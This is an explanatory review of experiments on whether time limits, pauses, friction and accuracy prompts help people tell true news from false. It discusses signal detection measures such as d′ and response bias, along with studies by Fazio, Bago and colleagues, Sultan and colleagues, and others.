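# Slowing down and accuracy prompts: do they help people tell true news from false?

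## What the claim says and how discernment is measured

False news is fabricated or misleading material presented as a news report. Much of it spreads through social media, where people scroll quickly through news mixed with other posts and can share a story with one click. A common proposal for limiting the damage is to slow people down or remind them that accuracy matters, so that they believe and share fewer falsehoods. Psychologists have tested this idea mostly in online surveys, with fewer trials on Facebook and Twitter (now X).

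The advice "slow down and you will spot false news" mixes several claims. One is that people judge the truth of news better when they have more time. Another is that pausing before sharing improves what people share. A pause is a kind of friction, which means added effort or delay before an action, such as an extra click. People also use the advice to justify accuracy prompts, which are short messages or tasks that bring accuracy to mind without saying which items are false. The claim here is that a prompt improves what people share, whether or not it slows them down.

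Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Someone might judge a headline more accurately after ten seconds of thought and still share it because it is funny. A pause might make people share less of everything, including true stories. A prompt might work without slowing people down. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) found in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* that people with six seconds to answer were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than people with no time limit. This is evidence that rushing harms discernment, but it doesn't show whether people who already take as long as they like would benefit from taking longer.

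### The inattention account

The case for accuracy prompts rests on a hypothesis about why people share falsehoods. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) propose that most people can tell true news from false and would prefer not to share something they knew to be false. But social media feeds draw their limited attention to other things, such as how many friends liked a post, whose side the story helps, or whether it is amusing. On this account, people share some falsehoods that they would have recognised if they had stopped to consider whether the story was true.

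Pennycook and Rand express the idea as a model of choice. The value, or utility, that a person expects from sharing an item is

U = −a₁β₁ × (how false the item is) + a₂β₂ × (its second feature) + … + aₖβₖ × (its k-th feature).

The other features might be political fit or humour. Each β is a preference, meaning how much the person cares about that feature. Each a is 1 if the person is attending to the feature at that moment and 0 if not, and only a limited number can equal 1 at once. The higher U is, the more likely the person is to share. Preferences stay fixed from one moment to the next, while attention shifts with the setting. According to the inattention account, people care about falsity at least as much as about the other features (β₁ is not the smaller weight), yet they often fail to think about it (a₁ is usually 0). A prompt makes a₁ equal 1 more often but does not change any β.

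Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader can attend to only one feature of a headline at a time, and gives falsity a weight of 3 and political fit a weight of 2. She sees a false headline that flatters her party. If she is thinking about politics, U is +2 and she will probably share it. If she is thinking about accuracy, U is −3 and she probably will not. For a true headline that flatters her party, the same shift of attention lowers U from +2 to 0, because she is no longer thinking about its politics and there is no falsity to count against it. The prompt therefore lowers the appeal of both headlines, by 5 for the false one and 2 for the true one. A test that used only false headlines would miss the drop for true ones.

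On this account, thinking about accuracy can only help people with stories they are able to recognise as false. It doesn't require them to slow down, since they could shift their attention to accuracy without taking any longer to decide. A rival view is that many people share falsehoods knowingly, in which case they would learn nothing new from a reminder about accuracy.

### The standard experiment

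Nearly all the evidence on judgement, and most of the evidence on sharing, comes from one type of study. Researchers collect real headlines, usually taking the true ones from mainstream news outlets and the false ones from fact-checking sites such as Snopes. They format them like Facebook posts, with a picture, a headline and a source, and show each participant a mixture of true and false, commonly in equal numbers. They randomly assign participants to a treatment (a time limit, a pause, a prompt) or a control group, so any difference between the groups beyond chance variation is due to the treatment. For each headline, participants are asked either whether they would share it or how accurate it is, which they answer with yes or no or on a scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate".

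Sultan and colleagues chose their headlines from a bank of 225 that other researchers had already tested on the public. They removed those that almost everyone got right or wrong, those with no clear political leaning, and those that many people had seen before. Each participant saw 16 true and 16 false headlines from the remaining 64, with half of each kind favourable to Republicans and half to Democrats. The analysis covered 760 Americans, who earned five pence for each correct answer. Researchers are now advised to test headlines on a separate sample beforehand, and Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) published one such test as a model in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*.

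The share of correct answers depends on how hard the chosen headlines are, so scores of 70% in one study and 75% in another may differ only because the studies used different headlines. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups who saw the same headlines are much more reliable. Questions about sharing measure sharing intentions, or what participants say they would share, which may differ from what they do share on a platform.

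### Discernment and response bias

Studies of this type measure two outcomes. Truth discernment is how much more often a person judges true news to be accurate than false news. Sharing discernment is how much more willing a person is to share true news than false news. The simplest measure of either is H − F, where H is the proportion of true items that a person accepts (calls accurate, or would share) and F is the proportion of false items that they accept.

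The subtraction leaves out response bias, a general tendency to call news true, or to call it false, whatever its actual truth. A person can avoid believing falsehoods by recognising them or by doubting everything. To separate response bias from discernment, many researchers use signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for experiments on how well people pick out a signal from noise. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues applied it to headlines in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*.

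The theory supposes that every headline gives the reader some impression of truthfulness. True headlines give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, and the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The reader sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and accepts whatever lies above it. How far apart the two distributions stand is the reader's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). Where the threshold lies, relative to the midpoint between them, is the response bias, written c:

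d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about +1, and 16% gives about −1. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts true and false items equally often. A positive c means a strict reader, who tends to reject; a negative c means a lenient one. (Some studies, including that of Sultan and colleagues, report bias with the sign reversed, so that a negative number marks a tendency to answer "false".)

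Suppose a reader accepts 70% of true items and 30% of false ones, a difference of 40 percentage points. Since z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.3) is −0.52, d′ is about 1.05 and c is 0. After seeing a warning that false news is everywhere, the reader accepts 60% of true items and 20% of false ones.

| Hypothetical reader | True items accepted (H) | False items accepted (F) | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
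| Before the warning | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 1.05 | 0 |
| After the warning | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Same sensitivity as before, much stricter | 39% | 9% | 30 points | 1.05 | 0.80 |

Belief in false items has fallen from 30% to 20%. Measured against the starting level, this is a relative reduction of a third, and a press release could truthfully report it. Yet the reader has hardly become better at telling true from false. The difference between belief in true and false items is still 40 points, and d′ has barely moved. The reader's c has changed because they have become more suspicious of everything, rejecting one more true story for each additional false one they reject. With equal numbers of true and false items, the reader gets 70% of answers right both before and after, so a count of correct answers doesn't show this change. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition*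 (2026) points out that, in the extreme case, someone who believes everything and someone who believes nothing can earn identical scores.

Signal detection measures also have drawbacks. The usual formulas assume that participants' impressions of true headlines vary as much as their impressions of false ones. The formulas also fail when a participant accepts all the true items or none of the false ones, because z is then infinite. Batailler and colleagues describe the usual correction, which replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. With 16 false headlines, a participant who accepts none is counted as accepting about 3%.

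### How well people discern without help

There would be little point in reminding people to tell true news from false if they could not do it. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, provides the broadest evidence on whether they can. It statistically pools 303 estimates of how people rate true and false news when no one has intervened, drawn from earlier studies in 67 publications with 194,438 participants from 40 countries.

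People rated true news as more accurate than false news. The pooled gap was 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings), and 298 of the 303 estimates were positive. If ratings followed a normal curve, a gap of that size would mean that a randomly picked true headline got a higher rating than a randomly picked false one almost four times out of five. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raw averages were 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. In the studies that had published individual answers, about 80% of people rated true news above false on average and about 12% did the reverse, so the result doesn't come from just a few gifted participants.

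Pfänder and Altay also asked which kind of mistake people make more. Suppose participants in one study accept 50% of true items and 20% of false ones, while those in a second accept 80% and 50%. Discernment is 30 points in both, but participants in the first study mostly err by doubting true news, and those in the second by believing false news. In the real data, doubting true news was the more common error, though by a modest margin (d = 0.32). People were much more sceptical of news that went against their political side, but they told true from false about equally well whichever side the news favoured.

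These averages probably overstate how well people tell true news from false in everyday life. Being asked to rate accuracy makes people think about it, while scrolling through a feed does not. Fact-checkers also choose which falsehoods to check, so the false headlines taken from them may not be typical. In three publications in the meta-analysis, researchers instead collected headlines automatically from news outlets as they appeared and had them checked soon afterwards. Discernment in those studies was lower than the overall average, and participants tended to believe too much. The tendency to doubt too much may therefore depend a good deal on which headlines researchers pick. The finding that people can discern at all is better supported, and *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, a review article based on signal detection theory, reaches the same conclusion.

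*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, which also tested an early accuracy prompt, found that participants discerned far less between true and false headlines when asked whether they would share them than when asked whether they were accurate. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng describe a starker case among American Democrats and Republicans, who showed high sensitivity when judging what was true but did no better than chance when deciding what they would share. Participants were also more reluctant to share headlines than to believe them, but this did not make their sharing decisions more accurate.

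The inattention account predicts this gap, but the gap does not establish the account, because people who knowingly share false stories, or who share for reasons unrelated to truth, would also produce it. A d′ near zero for sharing means that truth is not guiding the choice, but it does not show whether the person could have recognised the falsehood. Response bias in sharing also needs careful interpretation. Believing only half of all true news is a problem, but nobody is obliged to share every true story, and a strict threshold for sharing may only reflect a wish to share what friends will find interesting.

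Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, separate three sources of error: poor sensitivity, a low overall threshold, and "myside bias", a lower threshold for claims that suit one's own views. An intervention might reduce myside bias, and so reduce belief in false claims that suit people's views, without improving overall sensitivity. An experiment can detect this only if it includes both true and false headlines that suit each political side.

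### The dispute over measures

Some studies have shown participants only false items. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers using this design cannot tell a useful intervention from one that spreads general distrust. They recommend showing both true and false items and analysing the results in two steps. The main result should be the difference in discernment between the treatment and control groups, where discernment is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Researchers should then look at true and false items separately to see what changed, because discernment can rise when people believe falsehoods less, believe truths more, or shift their belief in both in the same direction by different amounts.

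Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, agree that people should rate both true and false headlines, but object to subtracting one average rating from the other. They argue that average ratings depend both on what people think of a headline and on how they use the scale. Higham had met this problem as a lecturer when he moved from Canada to Britain. He had to lower his average essay mark from about 70% to about 62% to fit local custom, although his opinion of the essays had not changed.

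They demonstrate this with a calculation that models people who rate headlines from 1 to 7, with sensitivity fixed at one standard deviation. When these people spread their answers across the whole scale, the average rating of true news exceeds that of false news by 0.997 points. When they become more reluctant to give high ratings, the difference is 1.184. When they answer mostly with 1s and 7s, it is 2.180. The difference score therefore more than doubles even though people's ability to tell true from false stays the same.

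Higham and colleagues recommend a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, a researcher takes each point on the rating scale, counts every rating at or above it as acceptance, and plots the resulting H against F. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment. The area varied by only 0.019 across their three cases.

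Yes-or-no answers have the same problem. The reader in the bottom row of the table above has the same d′ as the reader before the warning but a much stricter threshold, and H − F shrinks from 40 points to 30. People also set a stricter threshold for sharing than for judging, so part of the drop in H − F from one question to the other could come from the threshold alone. A stricter threshold could not explain a fall to chance level, however, because moving the threshold does not bring d′ to zero.

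The choice of measure can change a conclusion, as Higham and colleagues showed when they reanalysed data on *Bad News*, an online game meant to "inoculate" players against misinformation by letting them practise its tricks. An earlier study had found that after the game, players lowered their ratings of false posts more than their ratings of true ones, which looked like better discernment. In the reanalysis, discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, a difference well within chance, while players had become much more inclined to answer "unreliable". But when Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, they found that inoculation games and videos did improve discrimination, with no increase in response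 bias.

Difference scores and the signal detection measures d′ and c tend to agree when effects are large. Pfänder and Altay had to use difference scores because many publications report only averages, but where they had individual answers, d′ and c led to the same main findings. The risk of mistaking a change in how people use a scale for a change in discernment is greatest when effects are small. The effects of pauses and prompts are often so small that a modest change in scale use could produce similar results.

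Neither approach determines how much avoiding a false belief is worth compared with losing a true one. A simple difference weighs the two equally, as Guay and colleagues acknowledge, but real feeds contain far more true news than false. If the reader in the worked example sees 950 true stories and 50 false ones, the warning leads to 5 fewer false beliefs and 95 fewer true ones.

Ratios also matter when measuring sharing. Suppose friction halves all sharing, so that users who shared 30% of true items and 20% of false ones now share 15% and 10%. Sharing discernment drops from 10 points to 5, but people share half as many falsehoods, which make up the same proportion of what they share as before. This is a success if the aim is fewer falsehoods, but not if the aim is a higher proportion of true items. A study that reports the rates for true and false items separately lets readers assess both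 outcomes.

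## Experiments that limit the time people have

Researchers cannot easily make people think harder about a headline, but they can limit the time they have to think. If people are worse at telling true news from false when hurried, then something they do when they have more time must normally help them. Three experiments tested this by limiting how long people could read or answer. Truth discernment fell modestly in all three, but the studies differ on whether hurried people misjudge only false news or true news as well.

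### Limits on answering

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked one group of people to judge each headline twice and another group to judge it once, at their own pace. Participants saw 16 political headlines taken from social media, half of them true, with equal numbers favouring each American party. They answered yes or no to whether each headline accurately described an event that had happened. The first group had seven seconds to give their first answer, the average time people in an earlier test had needed to read a headline. They also had to remember a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid, which used up attention they might have given to the headline. They then saw the same headline again and answered with no deadline and no dots to remember. The researchers recruited 1,012 people from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and planned for about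 600 to answer twice and 400 once.

When they answered a second time, participants believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The coefficients imply that the odds of calling a false headline accurate fell by roughly a third. Someone who had accepted 30% of false headlines in a hurry would accept about 23% on reflection.

Asking a question twice might suggest to people that their first answer was wrong, and they might change it for that reason alone. The separate group avoids this problem because its members answered only once, and they still believed fewer false headlines than the hurried participants did at their first attempt. Hurried participants were also less willing than the separate group to believe true headlines that went against their own party, though haste made no difference to belief in true headlines that suited it.

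Bago and colleagues combined a deadline with a memory task, so their results cannot show how much harm the deadline did by itself. Sultan and colleagues used only a deadline. They first had 55 people judge the headlines at their own pace, and the median answer took 6.9 seconds. They then set a six-second limit for the main experiment. A countdown timer ran while participants decided, and anyone who missed the deadline lost the bonus for that headline. Of the 760 participants, 378 had the limit and 382 did not.

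Participants without the time limit judged 72.7% of headlines correctly, compared with 69.6% for those with it, a difference of about one correct answer over 32 headlines. The limit reduced sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) from 1.44 to 1.17, or by just under a fifth. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.18 to 0.34, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups were biased towards answering "false", and the limit changed this response bias by only 0.05, with an interval that includes zero.

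Response bias did not change, so the extra mistakes fell about equally on true and false headlines. In a feed of 950 true stories and 50 false ones, a three-percentage-point drop in accuracy on each kind would mostly make people doubt true stories. They would disbelieve about 29 more true stories and believe one or two more false ones.

In the experiment by Bago and colleagues, by contrast, most of the change was in belief in false headlines. In signal detection terms, if people believe more falsehoods and just as many truths, their sensitivity falls and they become readier to say "true". The dot task or the choice of headlines may explain the difference. The two sets of results are more similar than they first appear, because hurried participants in the earlier study also believed true headlines somewhat less when those headlines went against their party.

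Sultan and colleagues found that participants were much more likely to call a headline true if they recognised it. The six-second time limit slightly weakened this tendency, though one might expect hurried people to rely more on gut feeling, and familiar headlines feel true. Some participants may have had too little time for a headline to feel familiar, or the hurry may have made even familiar headlines harder to take in.

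### A limit on reading

Social media has no countdown timers, and people seldom judge 32 headlines in one sitting. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, tested people on their phones during their daily lives. The participants were 110 students, 96 of them women, at the University of Konstanz in Germany. Three times a day for two weeks, a notification invited them to judge a story that BBC News or the German broadcast news service *Tagesschau* had just published. They completed 93% of these surveys on average, which gave 4,189 usable judgements of 432 stories. *Samply Stream API*, which describes the software, calls the project a conceptual replication of the experiment by Bago and colleagues, meaning that it tests the same idea with different methods.

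For each survey, the software chose at random whether to cap reading time. With the cap, the story disappeared after seven seconds and the questions followed. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so the cap limited only their reading. Without it, the story stayed on the screen beside the questions. Participants rated how likely the story was to be correct, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 5 ("extremely likely"). The statistical model gives these averages:

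| Reading time | True news | False news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3.65 | 2.56 | 1.09 |
| Seven seconds | 3.59 | 2.77 | 0.82 |
| Change | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.27 |

The bottom right figure is the interaction, which is the amount by which the cap changed the gap between ratings of true and false news. Without the cap, participants rated true news 1.09 points above false news. The cap reduced that gap by 0.27 points, or about a quarter. Given the standard error of 0.07, the actual reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.41 points. Nearly all of it came from false news, which participants found more believable when they had only seven seconds to read it. The small drop in ratings of true news could be due to chance.

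Part of this loss may reflect a change in how participants used the rating scale, since the time limit made them less likely to choose "extremely unlikely" for false stories. But they also chose "somewhat likely" and "extremely likely" more often for false stories, which suggests that some of them believed those stories. Shevchenko and colleagues did not calculate d′, so the loss of a quarter that they found is not directly comparable with the loss of a fifth in the six-second experiment.

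Participants with the cap also had to answer from memory, while the others could look back at the story and check details as they chose a rating. Each item had a heading and up to three sentences. A person who reads four words a second gets through 28 words in seven seconds, so some participants probably never finished. At the end of each survey, participants learned whether the story was true and received a link to the original. When a story was false, they were more likely to open the link if their reading had been capped. Shevchenko and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted to read the story properly, which fits with their not having finished it. The 0.27-point difference may therefore reflect the effect of missing part of a story as well as that of thinking about it too little.

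These false stories had never circulated. The software sent each new story to an early-2024 version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and asked for two rewrites of the same length, one as close as possible to the original and one that was fake news. Participants saw the original, the faithful paraphrase or the fake, chosen at random. They gave originals and paraphrases similar ratings, so they were not simply marking down anything machine-written.

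Each false story in this study had a true counterpart. This avoided a problem with most headline experiments, in which true and false items come from different places and differ in topic, tone and source. But it also removed clues that readers normally use. Many people can quickly dismiss a story from a disreputable site or one that makes a lurid claim, and a seven-second cap would hardly hinder them. If GPT-4 had changed a figure or a name in a sober news report, they would have had to read closely to notice, and the cap would hurt more. On the other hand, people who write false news for a living try to make it appealing, which GPT-4 had no instruction to do. The study is good evidence that limiting reading time makes it harder to catch a falsehood planted in an ordinary news story, but the size of the effect may be quite different for the false news that circulates on social media.

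Shevchenko and colleagues also asked participants whether they would share each story. They were willing to share 11% of true stories and 7% of false ones, and the time cap did not detectably change the difference. This is weak evidence that time makes no difference to sharing. Participants were willing to share so few stories that there was little room for a fall, and the estimate is imprecise. The cap could have nearly halved or nearly doubled the odds of sharing false news relative to true news without the study detecting it. Participants had also just rated whether the story was correct, which works as an accuracy prompt. Two weeks of such questions, each followed by the right answer, may have made them unusually careful. The other two experiments did not ask about sharing.

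### From taking time away to adding it

Based on these results, Bago and colleagues suggest that interventions to promote deliberation may be effective, and Sultan and colleagues call the approach promising. But the experiments compared people who had too little time with people who had as much as they wanted. No group had to take longer than they wanted, so the experiments do not show whether making people slow down would help.

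Giving people more time than they choose to take may not help much. Participants in the pilot by Sultan and colleagues could have spent a minute on each headline, yet half their answers took less than seven seconds. People usually stop when they think they have the answer. If they stop too early, a forced delay might help, but only by making them reconsider an answer they had already settled on. In the main experiment, the unhurried participants also earned money for each correct answer, so they had a reason to use any extra time they thought would help.

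Unlike someone scrolling through a feed, those participants were already thinking about accuracy, because the researchers had asked them to judge it. The experiments show how much a few seconds help people who are trying to judge the truth, but provide little evidence about how someone looking for entertainment would use that time. That person might reread the headline, or look at the picture and the comments. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) make a similar point about a later experiment of their own, in which the condition without a deadline left people free to deliberate as they normally would but did not make them do so.

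The experiment in which people answered twice comes closest to a test of added time. Participants judged each headline first in a hurry and then again with no deadline. On the second try, they told true from false no better than a group who judged each headline once at their own pace, and they did slightly worse on headlines that went against their party. In a preliminary study of 623 people with politically neutral headlines, those who answered twice also did slightly worse than those who answered once. Bago and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer already given. The second look made up for some or all of the harm done by the hurried first one, but anchoring may have hidden a further benefit from the extra time, so the comparison does not settle whether added time helps.

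If people give most posts only a second or two, everyday scrolling is closer to the hurried condition than to the unhurried one, and a pause would restore missing time. One or two seconds is a much harsher limit than six or seven, so the gain from a pause could be larger than the losses measured here. But none of the three experiments used a limit that short, and only studies that add a pause can test whether people would spend the extra time considering whether the story is true.

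### Whether more thinking makes people more partisan

Even if a pause did make people think more, their thinking might not lead them to the truth. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and others have argued that people often use reasoning to defend the views of their own political group. On this view, a Democrat with time to think would find reasons to accept a false story that embarrassed Republicans and to reject a true one that embarrassed Democrats. Researchers call this motivated System 2 reasoning, after the term for slow, effortful thought. The main evidence for it is that Americans who are good with numbers are more divided along party lines over issues such as climate change and gun control than Americans who are not.

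If deliberation serves partisanship, people should favour their own side more when they have time to think. In the two-answer experiment, participants believed headlines that suited their party more readily than headlines that did not, but the difference was almost the same on the hurried first answer as on the unhurried second. The estimated change in this difference was 0.004, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.17. The coefficient for the fall in belief in false headlines was 0.38, so any partisan effect of deliberation was probably less than half that size. Sultan and colleagues also found that partisanship shifted people's answers as much with a six-second limit as without one.

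The six-second experiment does not show that the time limit affected the link between reflection and favouring one's own side. Participants took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that reward people for checking their first thought. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, you are now second, though many people say first. Among participants with no time limit, high scorers favoured their own side slightly more than low scorers did. With the limit, this pattern was no longer distinguishable from chance. These results seem to support Kahan's view, as if reflective partisans needed time to talk themselves into things, but the difference between the two groups was well within what chance could produce.

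Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, looked for the same pattern in far more data, pooling 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments. They found it, but it was small, so they advise treating it with caution. Some large studies with representative samples have also failed to find it. A stronger pattern in the pooled data was that reflective people, those who score well on trick questions, were considerably better at telling true news from false. Both findings are correlations. Reflective people may also read different news and know more about politics, so their scores don't show what extra time would do for anyone else.

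Deliberation can also lead people away from the truth for reasons other than party loyalty. In the climate study, Bago and colleagues showed Americans arguments for and against human-caused climate change. Some participants had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, and the rest had no constraints. The researchers also recorded what participants already believed about climate change. These beliefs only partly matched party, since most Republicans in the study accepted that humans are causing climate change. After accounting for these beliefs, the researchers found that deliberation did not increase partisan differences, but it did bring people's judgements closer to what they already believed. Without the constraints, people who accepted climate change agreed less with the arguments against it, and people who denied it agreed more.

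This can be rational, since someone who is fairly sure of a fact has good reason to doubt a source that contradicts it. But it means that the value of extra thought depends on what a person already believes. Most people know enough to doubt a crude political hoax if they think about it. But someone with false beliefs about the climate or a vaccine may think about a technical claim and become more confident in a false conclusion. The effect was strongest for unfamiliar arguments, and much of what appears in a news feed is unfamiliar.

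Research on conspiracy theories complicates this account. Bago, Rand and Pennycook, in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, used the two-answer method in two studies with about 1,000 people each. Deliberation had no effect on judgements of famous theories, such as a faked moon landing, perhaps because people had made up their minds long before. With little-known theories, it improved the judgements of both people strongly opposed to conspiratorial thinking and people strongly drawn to it. The second group should have become more credulous if thinking only brought judgements into line with existing beliefs. For people with views in between, deliberation made no detectable difference.

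## Experiments that make people pause

Researchers can test whether slowing down helps by adding a pause while people scroll through a feed, while they judge a headline, or just before they share it. There is little direct evidence, and most of it comes from a few survey experiments on judging and sharing. It is more about what people would share than about what they believe.

A pause also tends to come with something to read or do, such as a question about the headline or a warning about false news. If people then share fewer falsehoods, either the delay or the accompanying text or task may have helped them. A platform could add a two-second wait to its share button if the delay is enough, but if the question is what helps, people could answer it as fast as they liked.

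To separate the effect of waiting from the effect of an accuracy message, an experiment needs four groups: one that sees headlines as usual, one that has to wait in front of a blank screen, one that sees the message and can dismiss it at once, and one that sees the message and has to wait. None of the experiments below has all four.

### While scrolling

Research on interrupting people as they scroll often aims to help them spend less time on their phones. For *Scrolling in the Deep*, Meinhardt, Elhaidary and colleagues (2025) built an Android app that detected continuous scrolling on six services, including TikTok, Facebook and X. After 15 minutes without a break, an overlay told users it was time to stop for a while. They could dismiss it by tapping "okay". The analysis covered 72 Americans who used the app for a week. All had said they sometimes regretted how much they scrolled.

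The researchers measured how long people carried on after the overlay appeared and how much they resented it. People stopped after three and a half minutes on average, though some stopped at once and others continued for up to 67 minutes. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their agreement that the overlay threatened their freedom to choose at 3.55 on average. Sleepy people resented it less but did not stop sooner. Every long session triggered the overlay, so the researchers had no comparison group and could not tell whether it made people stop earlier.

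None of these outcomes concerns news, since participants did not judge any headlines and the researchers did not examine what they shared. A person can scroll past hundreds of posts in 15 minutes, so a pause meant to help with false news would have to come much sooner and more often. But Meinhardt and colleagues note that users become desensitised to interruptions of this kind.

Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, changed the TikTok feed. One version used paginated scrolling, which divides an endless feed into pages. Participants liked this version best, although its measured effects were subtler than those of other changes. The outcome was how far users felt in control of what they were doing, so this study did not measure discernment either. People might use a page break to think about the story they had just read or to decide whether to keep scrolling, and neither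 study can show which.

### While judging a headline

The best-known test of a pause is in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false* (Fazio, 2020). Fazio recruited 501 Americans from Mechanical Turk and showed them 24 political headlines, half of them true, formatted as Facebook posts. Participants rated how likely they would be to share each one, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 6 ("extremely likely"). Before each rating, 241 of them had to answer the request "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false", while the other 260 only gave the rating. Both groups read in the instructions that some of the headlines were false.

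Explaining lowered the average willingness to share false headlines from 2.11 to 1.79 on a six-point scale, while the rating for true headlines barely changed, from 2.17 to 2.20. The control group rated true headlines only 0.06 points higher than false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who explained, the gap was 0.41 points. Fazio acknowledges that the 0.32-point fall for false headlines is small, but most participants were reluctant to share any of the headlines, so the ratings had little room to fall. In the control group, 57% said they would be likely to share at least one false headline, compared with 39% of those who explained.

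Fazio also tested whether the task works on headlines people have seen before. At the start of the experiment, participants rated their interest in reading the stories behind 12 of the 24 headlines.

| False headlines | Control | Explained first | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2.16 | 1.74 | 0.42 |
| Seen earlier in the experiment | 2.07 | 1.85 | 0.22 |

The effect was about half as large for repeated headlines. Fazio suggests that familiarity made these headlines seem truer, so participants found it harder to convince themselves that they were false. A single viewing minutes earlier was enough to weaken the effect, and on social media a popular falsehood may reach the same person many times.

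*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) describes a follow-up by Pillai and Fazio (2023) that used the same request. The paper reports that in both studies the request reduced sharing of false headlines by about 30% and had no effect on sharing of true ones. The result therefore seems to hold up, at least in surveys.

Fazio offers three explanations for the effect: writing an answer may have made participants consult what they already knew, slowed them down enough to resist a first impulse, or suggested that they ought to care about accuracy. The experiment cannot separate these, because everyone who paused also had to think about whether the headline was true. Participants rated only how likely they were to share, so the experiment also doesn't show whether they became better at recognising falsehoods.

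The finding on true headlines may not apply to a real share button. Participants had to write an explanation whether or not they wanted to share the headline, so declining to share saved them no effort. If a platform asked for an explanation only after people pressed "share", they could avoid writing one by cancelling, and some would probably do that with true stories too.

### Questions just before sharing

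Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, tested shorter and longer versions of such a task. Their analysis covered 1,668 people from Mechanical Turk, who each saw up to ten claims and said whether they would share them. A "maybe" counted as half a "yes". A control group answered only this question. A second group first said whether the claim was accurate and how confident they were. A third group also wrote down their reasons, and a fourth did all of this and ticked their reasons on a checklist.

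Each added task reduced sharing further. Multiplying together the reductions at each step gives the following changes from the control group:

| Tasks before the sharing question | Sharing of false claims | Sharing of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | −37% | −18% |
| Judge accuracy and write reasons | −54% | −29% |
| Judge accuracy, write reasons and tick a checklist | −62% | −42% |

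People shared 23% fewer false claims for each true one when they were asked only the accuracy question, and 35% fewer when they also wrote reasons. The checklist reduced sharing of true and false claims about equally, so it made people share less without making them more selective.

The case for better sharing discernment is weaker in percentage points. For both the accuracy question and the written reasons, chance could explain the difference between the drop in sharing true claims and the drop in sharing false ones. The control group shared fewer false claims than true ones, so the same drop in points is a larger relative reduction for false claims. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that the ratio of true to false posts shared matters more than the difference. In their example, a user who shares 20% of true posts and 10% of false ones cuts both rates by five points. The difference is still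 ten points, but false posts fall from a third of what the user shares to a quarter.

Fazio found no drop in the sharing of true items, while this experiment found a substantial one. The choice of items may partly explain the difference. Fazio took the true headlines from outlets such as the *New York Times*, whereas some of the true claims here sounded far-fetched. Only about a quarter of participants believed that there are more trees on Earth than stars in the Milky Way, which the researchers classed as true. Someone who stops to think about a claim like that may well decide not to share it.

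Participants rarely shared claims they had judged to be false. The rate was 6% for those who judged only accuracy and 5% for those who also wrote reasons. Writing reasons mainly made people less willing to share claims they had just called accurate, some of which were false. They may have noticed how little they knew, or lost interest after the effort of writing.

More time would probably have made little difference when people were willing to share claims they believed were false. The researchers read 427 explanations for these choices, and the most common reason (22%) was that the claim was entertaining or that it would be fun to see who fell for it. Others wanted to start a debate or warn friends that the claim was false.

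The researchers discarded 5,403 of 21,113 responses as spam, mostly because participants had pasted in the headline or written something irrelevant. Spam rates differed between the groups, which may have left different kinds of people in each. If the researchers removed more of the careless participants from the writing groups, and careless participants share more falsehoods, the writing tasks would look more effective than they were.

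### An extra click compared with a warning

In the experiments by Fazio and by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, the people who paused also had to think about truth. Guriev and colleagues included a group that faced extra effort but no question about truth. During the 2022 American midterm elections, they showed 3,501 Twitter users four political tweets. The two true tweets reported that applications for student debt relief had opened and that Florida had ordered schools to separate bathrooms by biological sex. The two false ones claimed that the Supreme Court had voted to ban condoms and that President Biden was hiring more tax agents than the country has detectives. Participants could share one tweet on their own account, or none.

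The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. The control group went straight to the choice. The second group learned on the choice screen that they would have to confirm any retweet with an extra click. Before choosing, the third group read a warning that much false news circulates on social media and that they should think before retweeting. The fourth group could read fact-checks of the two false tweets before choosing. The fifth group had to estimate beforehand how likely each tweet was to be true and which party it favoured, and could earn money for good estimates.

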